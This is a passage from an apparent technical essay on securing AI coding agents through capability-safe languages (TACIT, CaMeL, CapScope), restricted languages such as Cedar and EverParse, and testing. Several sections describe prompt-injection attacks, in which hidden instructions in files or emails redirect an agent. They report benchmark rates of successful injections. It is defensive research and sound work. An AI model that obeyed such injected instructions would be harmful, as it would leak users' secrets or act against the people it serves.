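Many agents now carry out tasks by writing short programs that run immediately, before anyone could review them. This exposes them to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will read. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting what an agent's code can do if the agent follows such instructions, rather than trying to stop the agent from following them. Odersky designed Scala, so he has a stake in the result.

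The TACIT system compiles each program the agent submits and runs only those that pass the compiler's checks. A "safe mode" forbids unchecked casts, reflection and library functions that could bypass capability tracking. To use files, the agent names a directory and receives a capability that works only inside one block of code. At run time, the library refuses paths outside that directory.

Secret files arrive inside a wrapper type called `Classified`. The agent's code can transform the contents only with a pure function, which has no side effects, and the result stays in the wrapper. If the code prints the result, the user sees the real text and the agent sees asterisks. A policy language such as Cedar can list the tools an agent may call, but Odersky and colleagues argue that such lists cannot require a particular step of a program to have no side effects.

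TACIT was tested on a software project with a directory of secrets. Each of 12 ordinary tasks was paired with each of 10 prompt injections, and another 11 prompts asked for the secrets openly or under a pretext. With the wrapper, neither of two models leaked a secret in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Since the trials measured the leak that the types forbid, the absence of leaks mainly confirms that the implementation works. The agents' continued usefulness is more informative. With the wrapper, Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%, both higher than without it.

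The evidence is mixed on whether writing Scala makes models perform worse. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On real software bugs, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% with tool calls to 41.7% with TACIT. Zhao and colleagues, from the same group, then built LACUNA, in which the model writes much more of the agent's control flow in Scala. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with tool calls. The paper's abstract describes this result as "on par", which understates the 14-point gap.

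Retry rates may partly explain the difference, although the systems used different models. At most 8% of the programs in TACIT's τ²-bench trials needed another attempt, whereas the compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs DeepSeek wrote for LACUNA's retail tasks. A strict language hinders the model little when it only replaces simple tool calls, and more when the model has to write everything in it.

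### CaMeL and permissions attached to data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, lets agents keep writing Python but runs their code in a special interpreter. It separates the user's instructions from the data that the agent reads:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. It never sees the data.
2. A quarantined model processes untrusted text, for instance to find an address in a document. It cannot use any tools.
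3. The interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call.

If a user asks the agent to send Bob the notes of the last meeting, the program might be:

```
notes   = find_file("last meeting")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
send_email(address, notes)
```

Instructions hidden in the notes cannot add a line to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the notes. They might still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address. The interpreter can then block the email, because the notes are private and the recipient is not allowed to read them. CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they restrict where a value may go, whereas Miller's references determine what a piece of code can reach.

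AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted injections, allows a comparison. Odersky and colleagues took CaMeL's scores from its paper and ran TACIT with the same two models, and Zhao and colleagues later added LACUNA:

| | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks completed, o4-mini-high** | | | |
| Banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
| Workspace | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
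| Travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| **Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro** | | | |
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| **Successful injections, both models** | 1 | 1 | 8 |

All three systems blocked nearly all of the injections, in about 1,900 trials each. CaMeL's usefulness varied far more with the model, and it almost never completed a travel task with Gemini. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information that the task needs, so none of the systems could have reached 100%.

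The table also does not show what the same agents would achieve without protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured that on 112 professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output before deciding what to do next, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for output it has not seen, and needs full documentation of the format to have a chance of writing code that works.

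Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee does not extend to a team of agents, even if CaMeL protects each one. An agent may include text it has read in a request to another agent, which then treats the whole request as trusted. Their extension sends such text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model does not read. On their benchmark for teams, injections succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and none with the extension. Two older models accounted for most of the successful injections without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts to the model might do better.

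*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues against CaMeL's choice of Python because even a subset of Python makes it hard to establish in advance where information can flow. It proposes a small dedicated language with bounded loops and simple conditions. TACIT instead keeps a full language and uses its type system to check these flows before the program runs.

### A boundary around a whole module

WebAssembly applies the capability principle to compiled code. It is a low-level program format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and many other languages. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and cannot address anything outside it. It cannot make system calls, and the only outside functions it can call are the ones its host program supplies.

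WebAssembly *components* add typed interfaces to such modules. A component can receive a handle, a number that stands for a resource such as an open folder. The runtime looks up each handle in a table that it keeps for that component, so inventing a number gives no access to anything the component does not already hold. The archive program's interface might look like this, in simplified form:

```
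world unpacker {
  use wasi:filesystem/types.{descriptor};
  export unpack: func(archive: list<u8>,
                      folder: borrow<descriptor>);
}
```

The `descriptor` is a handle to a folder, and `borrow` means the component must give it back when the call ends. The file functions accept only paths relative to a handle and reject any that lead out of the folder. The interface includes no networking functions, so code inside the component cannot open a connection.

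A WebAssembly component can isolate an old C library without a rewrite. If a malicious archive makes `decompress` overrun a buffer, the damage is limited to the component's own memory and whatever it writes to the folder. But within the component, nothing separates one part of the C code from another. Odersky and colleagues count WebAssembly among the sandboxes, which restrict the resources a program can touch but not the flow of data between them. A component that may read a private file and call an online model can therefore send the file to the model.

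### Where the bounds fall short

Capabilities restrict code only as much as the people granting them choose to, and the easiest choice is to grant access to the whole disk. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who grants more access than the task needs makes attacks possible again. Defenders of the approach reply that overly broad access is at least easy to see. A reader of `unpack(archive, disk)` can ask why an unpacker needs the disk, whereas in Python the call would not show that the function had this access.

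Software can also divide permissions more finely. Bouras and colleagues built CapScope, which gives each agent in a team its own permissions. The agent that runs the tests cannot edit source code, and the agent that edits cannot use another agent's permissions. To test CapScope, they planted instructions to take an unwanted action in small Python projects with one bug each. The action occurred in 47 of 75 runs without restrictions, in 33 when the whole team shared a policy tailored to the task, and in 3 with CapScope.

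All three failures involved a file of instructions that agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues attribute such cases to grants wider than the subtask needed, or to injected text that influenced which permissions one agent requested for another. Two other runs failed to fix the bug because the initial grant was too narrow. The average run took 316 seconds, compared with 145 without restrictions, partly because agents kept retrying forbidden actions. The experiment used only one model and five small tasks, but the difference between 33 and 3 is large.

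A permission can also be appropriate when it is granted but too broad later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that needs a second file for one step of a task but keeps access to it until the task ends. The paper's system, PORTICO, withdraws the permission when the step is complete. It rejected all 10 attempts to reuse a permission after its step was complete, while an otherwise identical system that never withdrew permissions allowed all 10.

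Even a perfectly narrow grant permits some harm. An unpacker that may write to the user's folder can write the wrong contents there. It could also plant a script, which would be dangerous if the web server runs scripts from that folder. Capabilities can reduce such harm by letting a designer split a program so that the part that handles secrets cannot send them, as `Classified` does. But they cannot establish that a permitted action was the right one, so correctness still needs tests or proofs.

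Code can also leak information without using any permission. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a pure function that takes longer when a secret bit is 1, which someone with a clock could observe. Their guarantee does not cover such timing channels. The channel is slow, since leaking a 256-bit key one bit at a time would take at least 256 observations, and code inside the program cannot read it without a clock capability. A function can also leak only what it receives. For example, `decompress` receives one user's archive, and the person best placed to time it is the user who uploaded the archive and already knows its contents. The problem is much more serious for code that handles encryption keys.

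The most practical objection is that nearly all existing libraries assume ambient authority, whereas in a traditional capability language programmers have to pass every permission from the start of the program through each function on the way to the one that needs it. Scala reduces this work by allowing global capabilities, but any global object that uses one must declare it in a `uses` clause. Reviewers then have to read that clause as well as the function's signature. Programmers can also mark a library module `@assumeSafe` if it needs forbidden features internally. As with Rust's `unsafe`, this bypasses the restrictions, and the module becomes part of the trusted base.

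TACIT's reusable library took only about 1,000 lines, and each customer-service domain needed a few hundred more. But this code was a thin layer over a small set of tools, and retrofitting a large program would take much more work. Adding parameters and wrappers is the kind of tedious work that Seemann expects AI authors to do. If a library is not worth adapting, developers can isolate it in a WebAssembly component.

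### The archive program with one folder

In a capability-safe language without global capabilities, the website's owner could ask for these two signatures:

```
unpack(archive: Bytes, folder: Folder) -> Result
decompress(data: Bytes) -> Bytes
```

The first line shows that the program meets the third requirement, to write only inside the folder, because `Folder` is the only capability that `unpack` receives. It also shows that the program meets most of the fourth, to read and send nothing else, because `unpack` has no access to the network or other files. A `Folder` might still let it read the user's older uploads. If that matters, the owner can ask for the narrower `createOnly` object. The second line shows that `decompress` cannot access even the folder.

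Someone still has to check that `Folder` handles `..`, absolute paths and links correctly. On Linux, `Folder` could use `openat2` to handle them. Every program can share this library code, so an expert can check it once rather than for each program an agent writes. The Lean theorem about files outside the folder addressed a similar problem, but it required a model of the disk and a proof about this specific program.

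Capability-safe languages partly meet the first requirement. They have to be memory-safe, but capabilities of this kind do not stop a program from crashing or exhausting the server's memory. Like Rust's types, they leave the second requirement, exact restoration, unmet.

A theorem like lean-zip's would fill that gap, and capabilities would help with the unproved `IO` code that writes a Lean program's files. If that code could access only a folder passed to it, a reviewer could read its signature instead of every line.

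## The case for small, restricted languages

Capabilities limit which files and connections a program can reach, but not how complicated its use of them can be. Supporters of domain-specific languages (DSLs) would restrict that too, because the less a language can express, the more anyone can establish about a program written in it. If the language is small enough, software can answer most questions about a program without a proof from its author, and a person can often answer them by reading the code.

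### Why restriction pays

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever finish. Suppose a programmer had a function `halts(p, x)` that always answered correctly for program `p` on input `x`. The programmer could then write:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop_forever()
```

If `contrary` finishes when run on its own text, `halts` must have returned that it would run forever. If it runs forever, `halts` must have returned that it would finish. `halts` is wrong in both cases, so no such function can exist.

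Most questions about a program's behaviour are at least as hard as Turing's problem of telling whether it finishes. If we take any program that writes no files and add a last line that overwrites the website's login page, the new program overwrites the page only if the original finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a program overwrites the page would therefore also solve Turing's problem.

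This argument doesn't apply to a language without unbounded loops or recursion, because every program in it finishes. Each program also has a limited number of paths, and a tool can turn each path into a formula. But arithmetic can still make some questions impossible to answer. A single `if` can test whether a polynomial such as $x^3 + y^3 + z^3 - 114$ equals zero, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial, whether some whole numbers make it zero. A designer who wants a tool to be able to answer every question about a program must therefore limit the language, including its arithmetic, to features that a solver can always handle.

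### A policy as a formula

Amazon designed Cedar as a small, restricted language only for deciding who may do what in an application. When a user tries to open a photo, the application sends Cedar the user, the action and the photo, and Cedar returns "allow" or "deny". Policies have no side effects or general loops, and they can multiply numbers only by constants (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). Cedar denies a request unless a `permit` policy allows it, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`.

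AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing site, here slightly simplified:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"view", resource)
when {
  resource.owner == principal ||
  (resource.isPicture && !resource.private)
};
```

Let $o$ mean that the user owns the file, $i$ that the file is a picture, and $v$ that it is private. The policy allows a request to view the file exactly when

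$$o \vee (i \wedge \neg v).$$

Suppose an agent tidies this into three policies. One permits owners to view their files, another permits everyone to view pictures, and the third forbids viewing private files. Because `forbid` overrides `permit`, the new formula is

$$(o \vee i) \wedge \neg v.$$

To compare the two versions, which look equivalent, the analysis tool has an SMT solver search for a request that the old version allows and the new one denies. The solver finds one in which $o$ and $v$ are both true, so the new version locks owners out of their own private files. It finds no request that the new version allows and the old one denies, which proves that the rewrite gives nobody any new access.

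If a policy depended on only three yes-or-no facts, anyone could check all eight combinations by hand. Real policies also compare text, numbers and groups, so the number of possible requests is unlimited. Groups were especially difficult because a group can belong to other groups but never to itself, even indirectly, and a solver may time out when this rule is stated for all groups. Cutler and colleagues noticed that any one policy looks at only a limited number of users and groups, so it is enough to state the rule for those.

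The resulting analysis is sound and also complete, meaning that every violation it reports corresponds to a request that could occur. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves both properties in Lean, although users still have to trust the solver. The proofs took 505 hours, compared with 111 for the code they cover. After that, adding and proving five kinds of analysis took one working day. The solver usually needed less than 40 milliseconds per question, and it found redundant or overlapping policies in three of eight sample applications that Cedar's developers had published.

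Fast, exact answers are useful to an AI author. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a product in which a model drafts policies from English and the analysis flags suspicious ones, such as a refund rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" and so never allows anything. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer, either a person or another model, approves short conditions, and the system uses them to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. If a draft gets one of these requests wrong, the model receives that request and tries again. In 200 test cases, 89.0% of the final policies allowed exactly the same requests as a reference policy, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote policies directly.

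### Proofs and random tests of Cedar itself

These results are of little use if Cedar's own software is wrong. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how its developers check it. They wrote a readable model of Cedar in 1,673 lines of Lean and proved, for example, that Cedar denies any request that matches a `forbid` policy. The production version is 15,693 lines of Rust, which they did not prove correct. Instead, they use differential testing, running millions of random policies and requests through both versions every day and comparing the results. For parts with no Lean model, such as the parser, they test general properties, for instance that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

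| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 | The validator, which checks policies for type errors, could run forever |
| Random tests comparing Rust with Lean | 10 | The two versions measured the length of a text differently |
| Random tests of the Rust code's properties | 11 | The formatter dropped comments |

The random tests missed at least nine other bugs. One was the bug that made the validator run forever, which a random input would almost never trigger. Others were in functions that no test called, or appeared only with malformed policies that the test generator never produced. At least one disagreement came from an error in the Lean model, which rejected a valid internet address. Differential testing thus also checks the specification, which is assumed to be correct in a proof.

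### A restricted language with a complicated checker

A restricted language can still need a complicated checker. Linux's eBPF runs small programs inside the operating-system kernel. These programs cannot loop forever, and they can use only the memory and functions that the kernel makes available. Before Linux loads a program, a checker called the verifier follows the paths through it and tracks the smallest and largest value each register could hold. If the program reads byte `r3` of a 64-byte packet, the verifier must establish that `r3` is never above 63.

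A few rules for addition and comparison would cover simple filters, but programmers wanted to do more. In 2014 eBPF allowed no loops and at most 4,096 instructions. In 2019 Linux began to accept loops with a fixed limit and to let the verifier examine up to a million instructions per program. Most eBPF programs also come from an optimising C compiler, so the verifier must handle whatever code that compiler produces. The verifier's main file grew from about 2,000 lines of C to more than 20,000 within ten years.

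The verifier that checks eBPF programs for Linux has itself contained errors. At a hacking contest in 2020, Manfred Paul exploited an error in how it calculated the range of values a register could hold after a 32-bit comparison. The verifier accepted a program that could read and write the kernel's memory, which let an ordinary user take over the machine. Researchers found more errors of this kind, and by default Linux now lets only privileged users load eBPF programs. In 2023 Harishankar Vishwanathan and colleagues turned the range calculations of 16 kernel versions into formulas. They found new errors in older versions and proved the calculations in the newest of the 16 sound, but the rest of the verifier has no such proof.

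Cedar has grown more slowly. According to Torlak, formalising the addition of dates and times took 26 working days, and extending the proved analysis took another eight. That is a lot of work for a feature most languages have from the start, but the analysis stayed sound.

### Parsers generated from a description

EverParse removes the handwritten checking code altogether. An author describes a data format, and EverParse generates C code that accepts exactly the inputs that fit the description, with proofs that the code is correct and memory-safe. A field can carry a condition:

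```
UINT8 month { 1 <= month && month <= 12 };
```

Microsoft uses such parsers to check network packets in its Azure cloud. The generated code reads its input once, from front to back, without backtracking.

Some access rules fit into this form too. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) packs the user's role, eight rules and the request into a 75-byte record. The parser accepts the record only if the user is within a rate limit and at least one rule permits the request. The 245-line description produces about 4,000 lines of C, and a solver found all the proofs automatically. One proof covers every set of rules that fits the record, so an administrator can edit the rules without a new proof.

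Unlike Cedar, this design has no separately written engine that could behave differently from the model. But Cedar can express a rule such as "every address that begins with `/api/`", and this design cannot, because matching a pattern of unknown length may require backtracking. Iammongkol and colleagues show that the language still covers the full 420-address access list of OPNsense, a real firewall.

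### Checking AI-written server scripts

Ansible is a language for setting up servers. Its programs mostly list tasks, such as installing a package or copying a file. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, present Astrogator, which checks AI-written Ansible programs against a *formal query*, a request in stylised English with an exact meaning. The check works as follows:

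1. The user confirms a query such as `install numpy`.
2. A knowledge base supplies details that the user may not know, for instance that Debian calls this package `python3-numpy`.
3. Astrogator translates the query and the program into the same simple notation for reading and changing a machine's state.
4. It runs both with placeholders for unknown facts. If the program tests whether a file exists, Astrogator follows both possibilities and records the changes made in each.
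5. It accepts the program if, in every case that the query covers, the program makes all the required changes. The program may also do other things or rely on extra assumptions, and Astrogator can list these for the user.

Councilman and colleagues had each of six models write ten programs per task for 21 tasks, 1,260 in all. In tests on real systems, 334 were correct. Astrogator accepted 277 of these (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect programs (92%).

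Even so, one in five of the programs Astrogator accepted was wrong. Most of these mistakes came from one task, copying a file from one place on a server to another. All 60 programs written for this task failed the tests, generally because they copied the file from the administrator's machine instead, and Astrogator accepted 49 of them. Such a program would work if the administrator's machine held a file with the right contents. Astrogator reports that assumption, but the researchers ignored these reports in the experiment, so an attentive user could catch more of the mistakes. On the other hand, the researchers wrote the queries themselves, and Astrogator's guarantee would be wrong if a user approved an incorrect query.

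Ansible tasks can also run any shell command, which lets programs get around the language's restrictions. The researchers told the models not to use shell commands, but 130 programs did. Astrogator rejected all of them, including nine that worked, because it has no description of what shell commands do. Councilman and colleagues doubt that their method would suit Python or C. A query language meant to cover everything those languages can do would either leave a lot out or contain a lot of technical detail that users could not judge.

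### General languages with fewer features

Some designers have tried to keep a language general but remove whatever makes its programs hard to follow. Marron (2024), in *Toward Programming Languages for Reasoning*, argues that people, language models and automatic analysers struggle with many of the same features. Python's `min`, for instance, fails on an empty list, which a reader learns only from the documentation. In C#, the type of the corresponding function can show that there may be no result. Marron lists seven sources of difficulty and has designed a language, Bosque, to remove or limit them.

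Two newer languages are meant specifically for AI authors. Szymon Teżewski created Aver, and Mark Edmondson created AILANG with a lot of help from AI. All three designers arrived at something close to a small functional language, in which programs compute new values and never change old ones.

| Removed | Reason | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Values that change | A reader has to find every place that might change them | Bosque, Aver, AILANG |
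| Loops | A reader has to work out what holds after any number of rounds | Bosque, Aver, AILANG |
| Exceptions | An error can jump to a distant part of the program | Aver |
| Closures | A function can depend on values that its parameters do not show | Aver |
| Indirect imports | Code can use names from files that the reader has not opened | AILANG |
| Unspecified order, as in some dictionaries | The same program can give different results | Bosque |

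Aver and AILANG also require each function to declare its effects, such as using the network. In *A prompt is a request. A language is the law*, Teżewski describes Aver as deliberately inconvenient to write, on the assumption that an AI will write the code and people will only review it. Aver requires a `verify` block next to each non-trivial function without effects. The block contains example inputs and expected results, so despite its name it is closer to a test than a proof. AILANG can check stated conditions with an SMT solver. In one example, a function that subtracts a discount from a price is supposed to return at least zero, and the solver finds a counterexample with a price of 0 and a discount of 1.

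These languages are less restricted than Cedar, so their guarantees are weaker. Aver and AILANG replace loops with recursion, which can also run forever, so Turing's result still applies. Edmondson, in *Programming Languages for AI, not Humans* (2026), suggests that removing loops makes repetition "total", meaning that it always ends. That would be true only if the compiler also required evidence that the recursion stops, as Lean's does.

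There is little evidence on how well the new languages work. Marron offers two case studies, on validating programs and on generating code. Teżewski gives no measurements for Aver. Edmondson had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve his own set of programming problems in AILANG and in Python. The model's success rate was 66.7 percentage points lower in the first version of AILANG than in Python, and 4.5 points higher in the latest version. He used the results to decide what to change in the language, so part of the gain may be specific to those problems. Weaker models often solved a problem in Python but failed to solve it in AILANG.

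The checkers are also new. Teżewski, writing as jasisz, says that Claude and Codex wrote Aver's interpreter in Rust and that he cannot verify all of it. A reviewer who relies on Aver's rules has to trust that code.

### What a small language leaves to the rest of the program

Tasks tend to outgrow small languages. A site that begins with owners and guests soon needs rules about dates, locations and spending limits. The language's users then ask for more features, as eBPF's did, or use an escape hatch like Ansible's shell commands. Supporters can cite Cedar as evidence that a language can grow without losing its guarantees if its designers add features slowly. They can also treat any use of an escape hatch as a sign that a change needs closer review. If nearly all changes fit the small language, people have more time to read the few that don't.

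Training data also contains few programs in a new or specialised language. This was clearly a handicap for AILANG at first, and it still is for weaker models. But a small language's full description fits into a prompt, and a precise counterexample can make up for some of the missing training data, as the improvement from 66% to 89% for Cedar policies suggests.

A harder problem is that complexity can move into the host program, the ordinary software around the restricted part. Cedar protects a photo only if the application calls Cedar and supplies the photo's true owner. Iammongkol and colleagues assume that the login system gave each user the right role. The host program can also limit the analysis of rules in Google's Common Expression Language (CEL), which many systems use for short rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a solver that checks AI-written CEL rules. It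 can detect that a rewrite missing one pair of brackets would open port 443 outside the production system. But a host program can add its own functions to CEL, and the solver returns "Inconclusive" if a possible violation depends on a function it has no description of.

But the host program would exist anyway, and without a policy language it would also contain the access rules. Cutler and colleagues show a program like this, in which four nested conditions decide who can read a list and a programmer could easily leave out a `not`. With Cedar, a reviewer of the host program only has to check that it calls Cedar with the right data before each action.

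### The archive format as a description

For the archive program, the author could describe the format and let EverParse generate the code that reads it. Here is part of a description for one entry in a .zip file, in simplified notation:

```
typedef struct _Entry {
  UINT32    signature  { signature == 0x04034b50 };
  UINT16    method     { method == 0 || method == 8 };
  UINT32    packedSize;
  UINT32    fullSize   { fullSize <= 100000000 };
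  UINT16    nameLength { nameLength >= 1 };
  NameStart first;
  NameByte  rest[:byte-size nameLength - 1];
  UINT8     data[:byte-size packedSize];
} Entry;
```

The signature marks the start of an entry. Method 0 means uncompressed data, and method 8 means DEFLATE. The name and the data have exactly the lengths given in the header, and the generated parser rejects an archive that ends too early. No one has to read the parser's C code to know that a false length cannot make the parser overrun its memory.

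Suppose that `NameByte` allows only letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores, and that `NameStart` allows the same characters except the dot. A name then cannot contain a slash or be `..`, so it always refers to something directly inside the folder. What remains is close to the original three lines:

```
for entry in parse(archive):
    folder.create(entry.name,
                  decompress(entry.data, entry.fullSize))
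```

If `create` makes only new, ordinary files, as the create-only object in a capability-safe language does, a link cannot redirect a write to another location either. The program then meets the third requirement, to write only inside the folder, and a reviewer can see this from the description of names and the one call that writes.

The drawback is that the site now rejects archives with subfolders, which many users will want to upload. To allow slashes, the author would have to check each part of a path for `..`, probably in ordinary code. The description also fails for archives from programs that compress data as it arrives. These programs write an entry's size after its data, so a parser that reads only forwards can't find the end of the data. The full .zip format has a list of entries at the end of the file, and ordinary code would have to find that list first.

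An archive's list of its contents repeats information from the entries themselves, and the two can disagree. A virus scanner might read one and the unpacker the other. Iammongkol and colleagues describe a similar flaw in a Palo Alto Networks firewall, where two components interpreted the same web address differently, allowing an attacker to bypass the login. If the scanner and the unpacker both used parsers generated from one description, they would read every archive the same way.

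The largest piece of ordinary code is still `decompress`. DEFLATE data begins with tables that determine how to read the bits after them, and a description of fixed fields and lengths can't express that. `decompress` must also stop once its output reaches `fullSize`, because the declared size may be false. The owner could use the proved decompressor from lean-zip or isolate an old C library in a WebAssembly component. The restricted language would then cover reading headers and names, where the original program went wrong, and the proof would cover exact restoration.

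## The case for familiar languages, and what stricter ones cost

Under every design so far, programmers give up a permissive compiler, libraries that can open any file, or a general-purpose language. Another view is that models should keep writing Python, Java or C, and people should put the effort into testing the result. Alperen Keles, who researches software testing, argued for much of this in *Test, don't (just) verify*, a December 2025 essay. He welcomes proofs and expects them to become far more common, but rejects the claim that they will make tests unnecessary.

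Supporters of familiar languages point out that models were trained on far more Python than Lean, so they expect models to write Python better. They add that tests check the program that actually runs, with its real compiler and disk, and that developers could run an enormous number of tests in the time a proof takes.

### Tests that a program invents

Programmers usually write a test by picking one input and the output they expect. An agent that tests its own code this way will tend to pick cases it wrote the code to handle. Other methods generate the inputs automatically.

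In *property-based testing*, the programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool tries to break it. The method became known through QuickCheck, a tool for Haskell. A property for the archive program might look like this in Python:

```
@given(entries=lists(tuples(entry_names(), binary())))
def test_stays_inside(entries):
    site = fresh_copy_of_site()
    before = snapshot(site, leaving_out="uploads/ana")
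    unpack(make_archive(entries), site / "uploads/ana")
    assert snapshot(site, leaving_out="uploads/ana") == before
```

The first line makes the tool generate lists of entries, each with a name and some bytes. For each list, the test records every file outside the user's folder, unpacks the archive and checks that none of those files changed. A real version would also allow `unpack` to refuse an archive. The Lean theorem about files outside the folder states nearly the same property, but for every archive rather than only the generated ones.

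Whether the test finds the bug depends largely on how `entry_names()` generates names. If it picks ten characters at random from a set of 64, only one name in $64^3 = 262{,}144$ will begin with `../`, so a test of a thousand names will nearly always miss the bug. If it starts a quarter of the names with `../`, the chance that 100 names all miss is $0.75^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-13}$. Whoever writes the generator therefore has to know about `..`, just as a reviewer would. But every project can reuse a good generator of hostile file names, whereas a reviewer has to apply the same knowledge again to each program.

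When a test fails, the tool *shrinks* the input. Teaching slides from the University of Maryland list typical steps, such as trying smaller numbers, shorter text and lists with some elements removed. An archive with 40 entries might shrink to one empty file called `../a`, which anyone can run to see the fault.

*Fuzzing* needs no stated property, because it looks for crashes. Most fuzzers start from valid examples, change a few bytes and keep any variant that reaches code no earlier input reached. Random bytes would match the four-byte signature of a .zip entry about once in four billion tries, but a fuzzer that starts from real archives already has the signature and can go on to reach `decompress`. For C code, programmers usually fuzz a special build that stops at the first access outside a block of memory, because such errors often don't crash an ordinary build. Fuzzing is a good way to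 look for violations of the owner's first requirement but is of little use for the second, because an unpacker that restores the wrong bytes may never crash.

*Differential testing*, which Cedar's developers use to compare their Rust code with a Lean model, needs no stated property either. The website's owner could run a new `decompress` and zlib on millions of archives and compare the results. Keles cites a campaign that ran random C programs through several compilers. It found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in Clang, the compilers most C programmers use, but only two in the verified compiler CompCert, both in its unverified parser. This result supports using both random testing and proof. But differential testing cannot detect an error that both programs share, which is a real risk if the same model wrote both.

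A long run of passed random tests limits how often a program is likely to fail. If a fraction $p$ of inputs cause a failure, then $n$ random tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. After a million passes, the owner can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million inputs fail. But this holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests, so it doesn't cover archives that an attacker chooses deliberately.

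### What tests can reach that proofs cannot

A proof needs a mathematical model of whatever it is about, and Keles points out that some things have no good model. His main example is running time, which depends on caches and on how a processor guesses which instructions come next, and these differ between processors. A programmer can find out which of two machines runs a program faster by running it on both. The archive program's Lean theorem likewise relies on a model of a disk, which its property test avoids by using a real one.

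Tests also help people who want a proof. If an agent has failed to prove a theorem, the theorem may be false, or the agent may not have found the proof yet. A test that finds a counterexample shows that the theorem is false. This is why Rocq users have QuickChick, a descendant of QuickCheck. Keles counts QuickChick among the three most popular Rocq packages.

Another of his objections holds up less well, because proved code no longer has to be slow. Proof assistants traditionally define a number by counting up from zero, so adding a million to a million takes about a million steps. Developers can substitute the processor's own integers when they translate the program, but then they have to trust that the substitution is correct. Lean's compiler, however, already handles numbers efficiently, and lean-zip has run faster than a Rust implementation.

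A year later, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) accepts that AI has made verification mainstream, as Kleppmann had predicted. He still trusts a bug report more than a claim of verification, because the report contains one failing input that anyone can rerun, whereas a proof covers all inputs but is only as good as its definitions, which are hard to review. He would like people to name the properties they proved instead of talking about "formally verified software". He also thinks that correctness gets harder to define the closer software comes to its users, so it is harder to define for a user interface than for a database.

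The argument about bug reports is good, but it applies only to tests that fail. When tests pass, someone has to judge whether they checked the right properties and whether the generator tried the dangerous cases, which is much the same problem as judging a specification. Keles notes that researchers still find bugs in SQLite, a widely used database with millions of tests.

### Do models write best what they have seen most?

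Models clearly do worse in languages with almost no existing code. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested older models on short problems. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 97% of one standard set in Python, but only 5% in Gleam and 7% in MoonBit, two young languages. It solved 87% in Haskell, which is also much rarer than Python, so a language probably doesn't have to be popular as long as there is enough code for a model to learn from.

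With newer models, the difference shows up mainly in token use. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) tested five recent models on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. It describes coding agents as very effective across languages, but their token use varied sharply by language, even after controlling for difficulty. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote programs that did not compile. They also used tokens revising solutions that already passed.

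Yusuke Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, had Claude Code write and then extend a small version-control program in 13 languages. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* (2026) reports that Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the fastest and cheapest over 600 runs. Languages with static types were 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. Adding a type checker to the same language is a fairer test of types, because part of this gap may come from the extra files that some languages require. Python took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long with the type checker mypy as without it, and Ruby took 2.0 to 3.2 times as long with a checker called Steep. Still, in the second half of the task, the slowest language, Haskell, took only about a minute longer than Ruby, so a type system that saves a reviewer even a few minutes would be worth the extra time.

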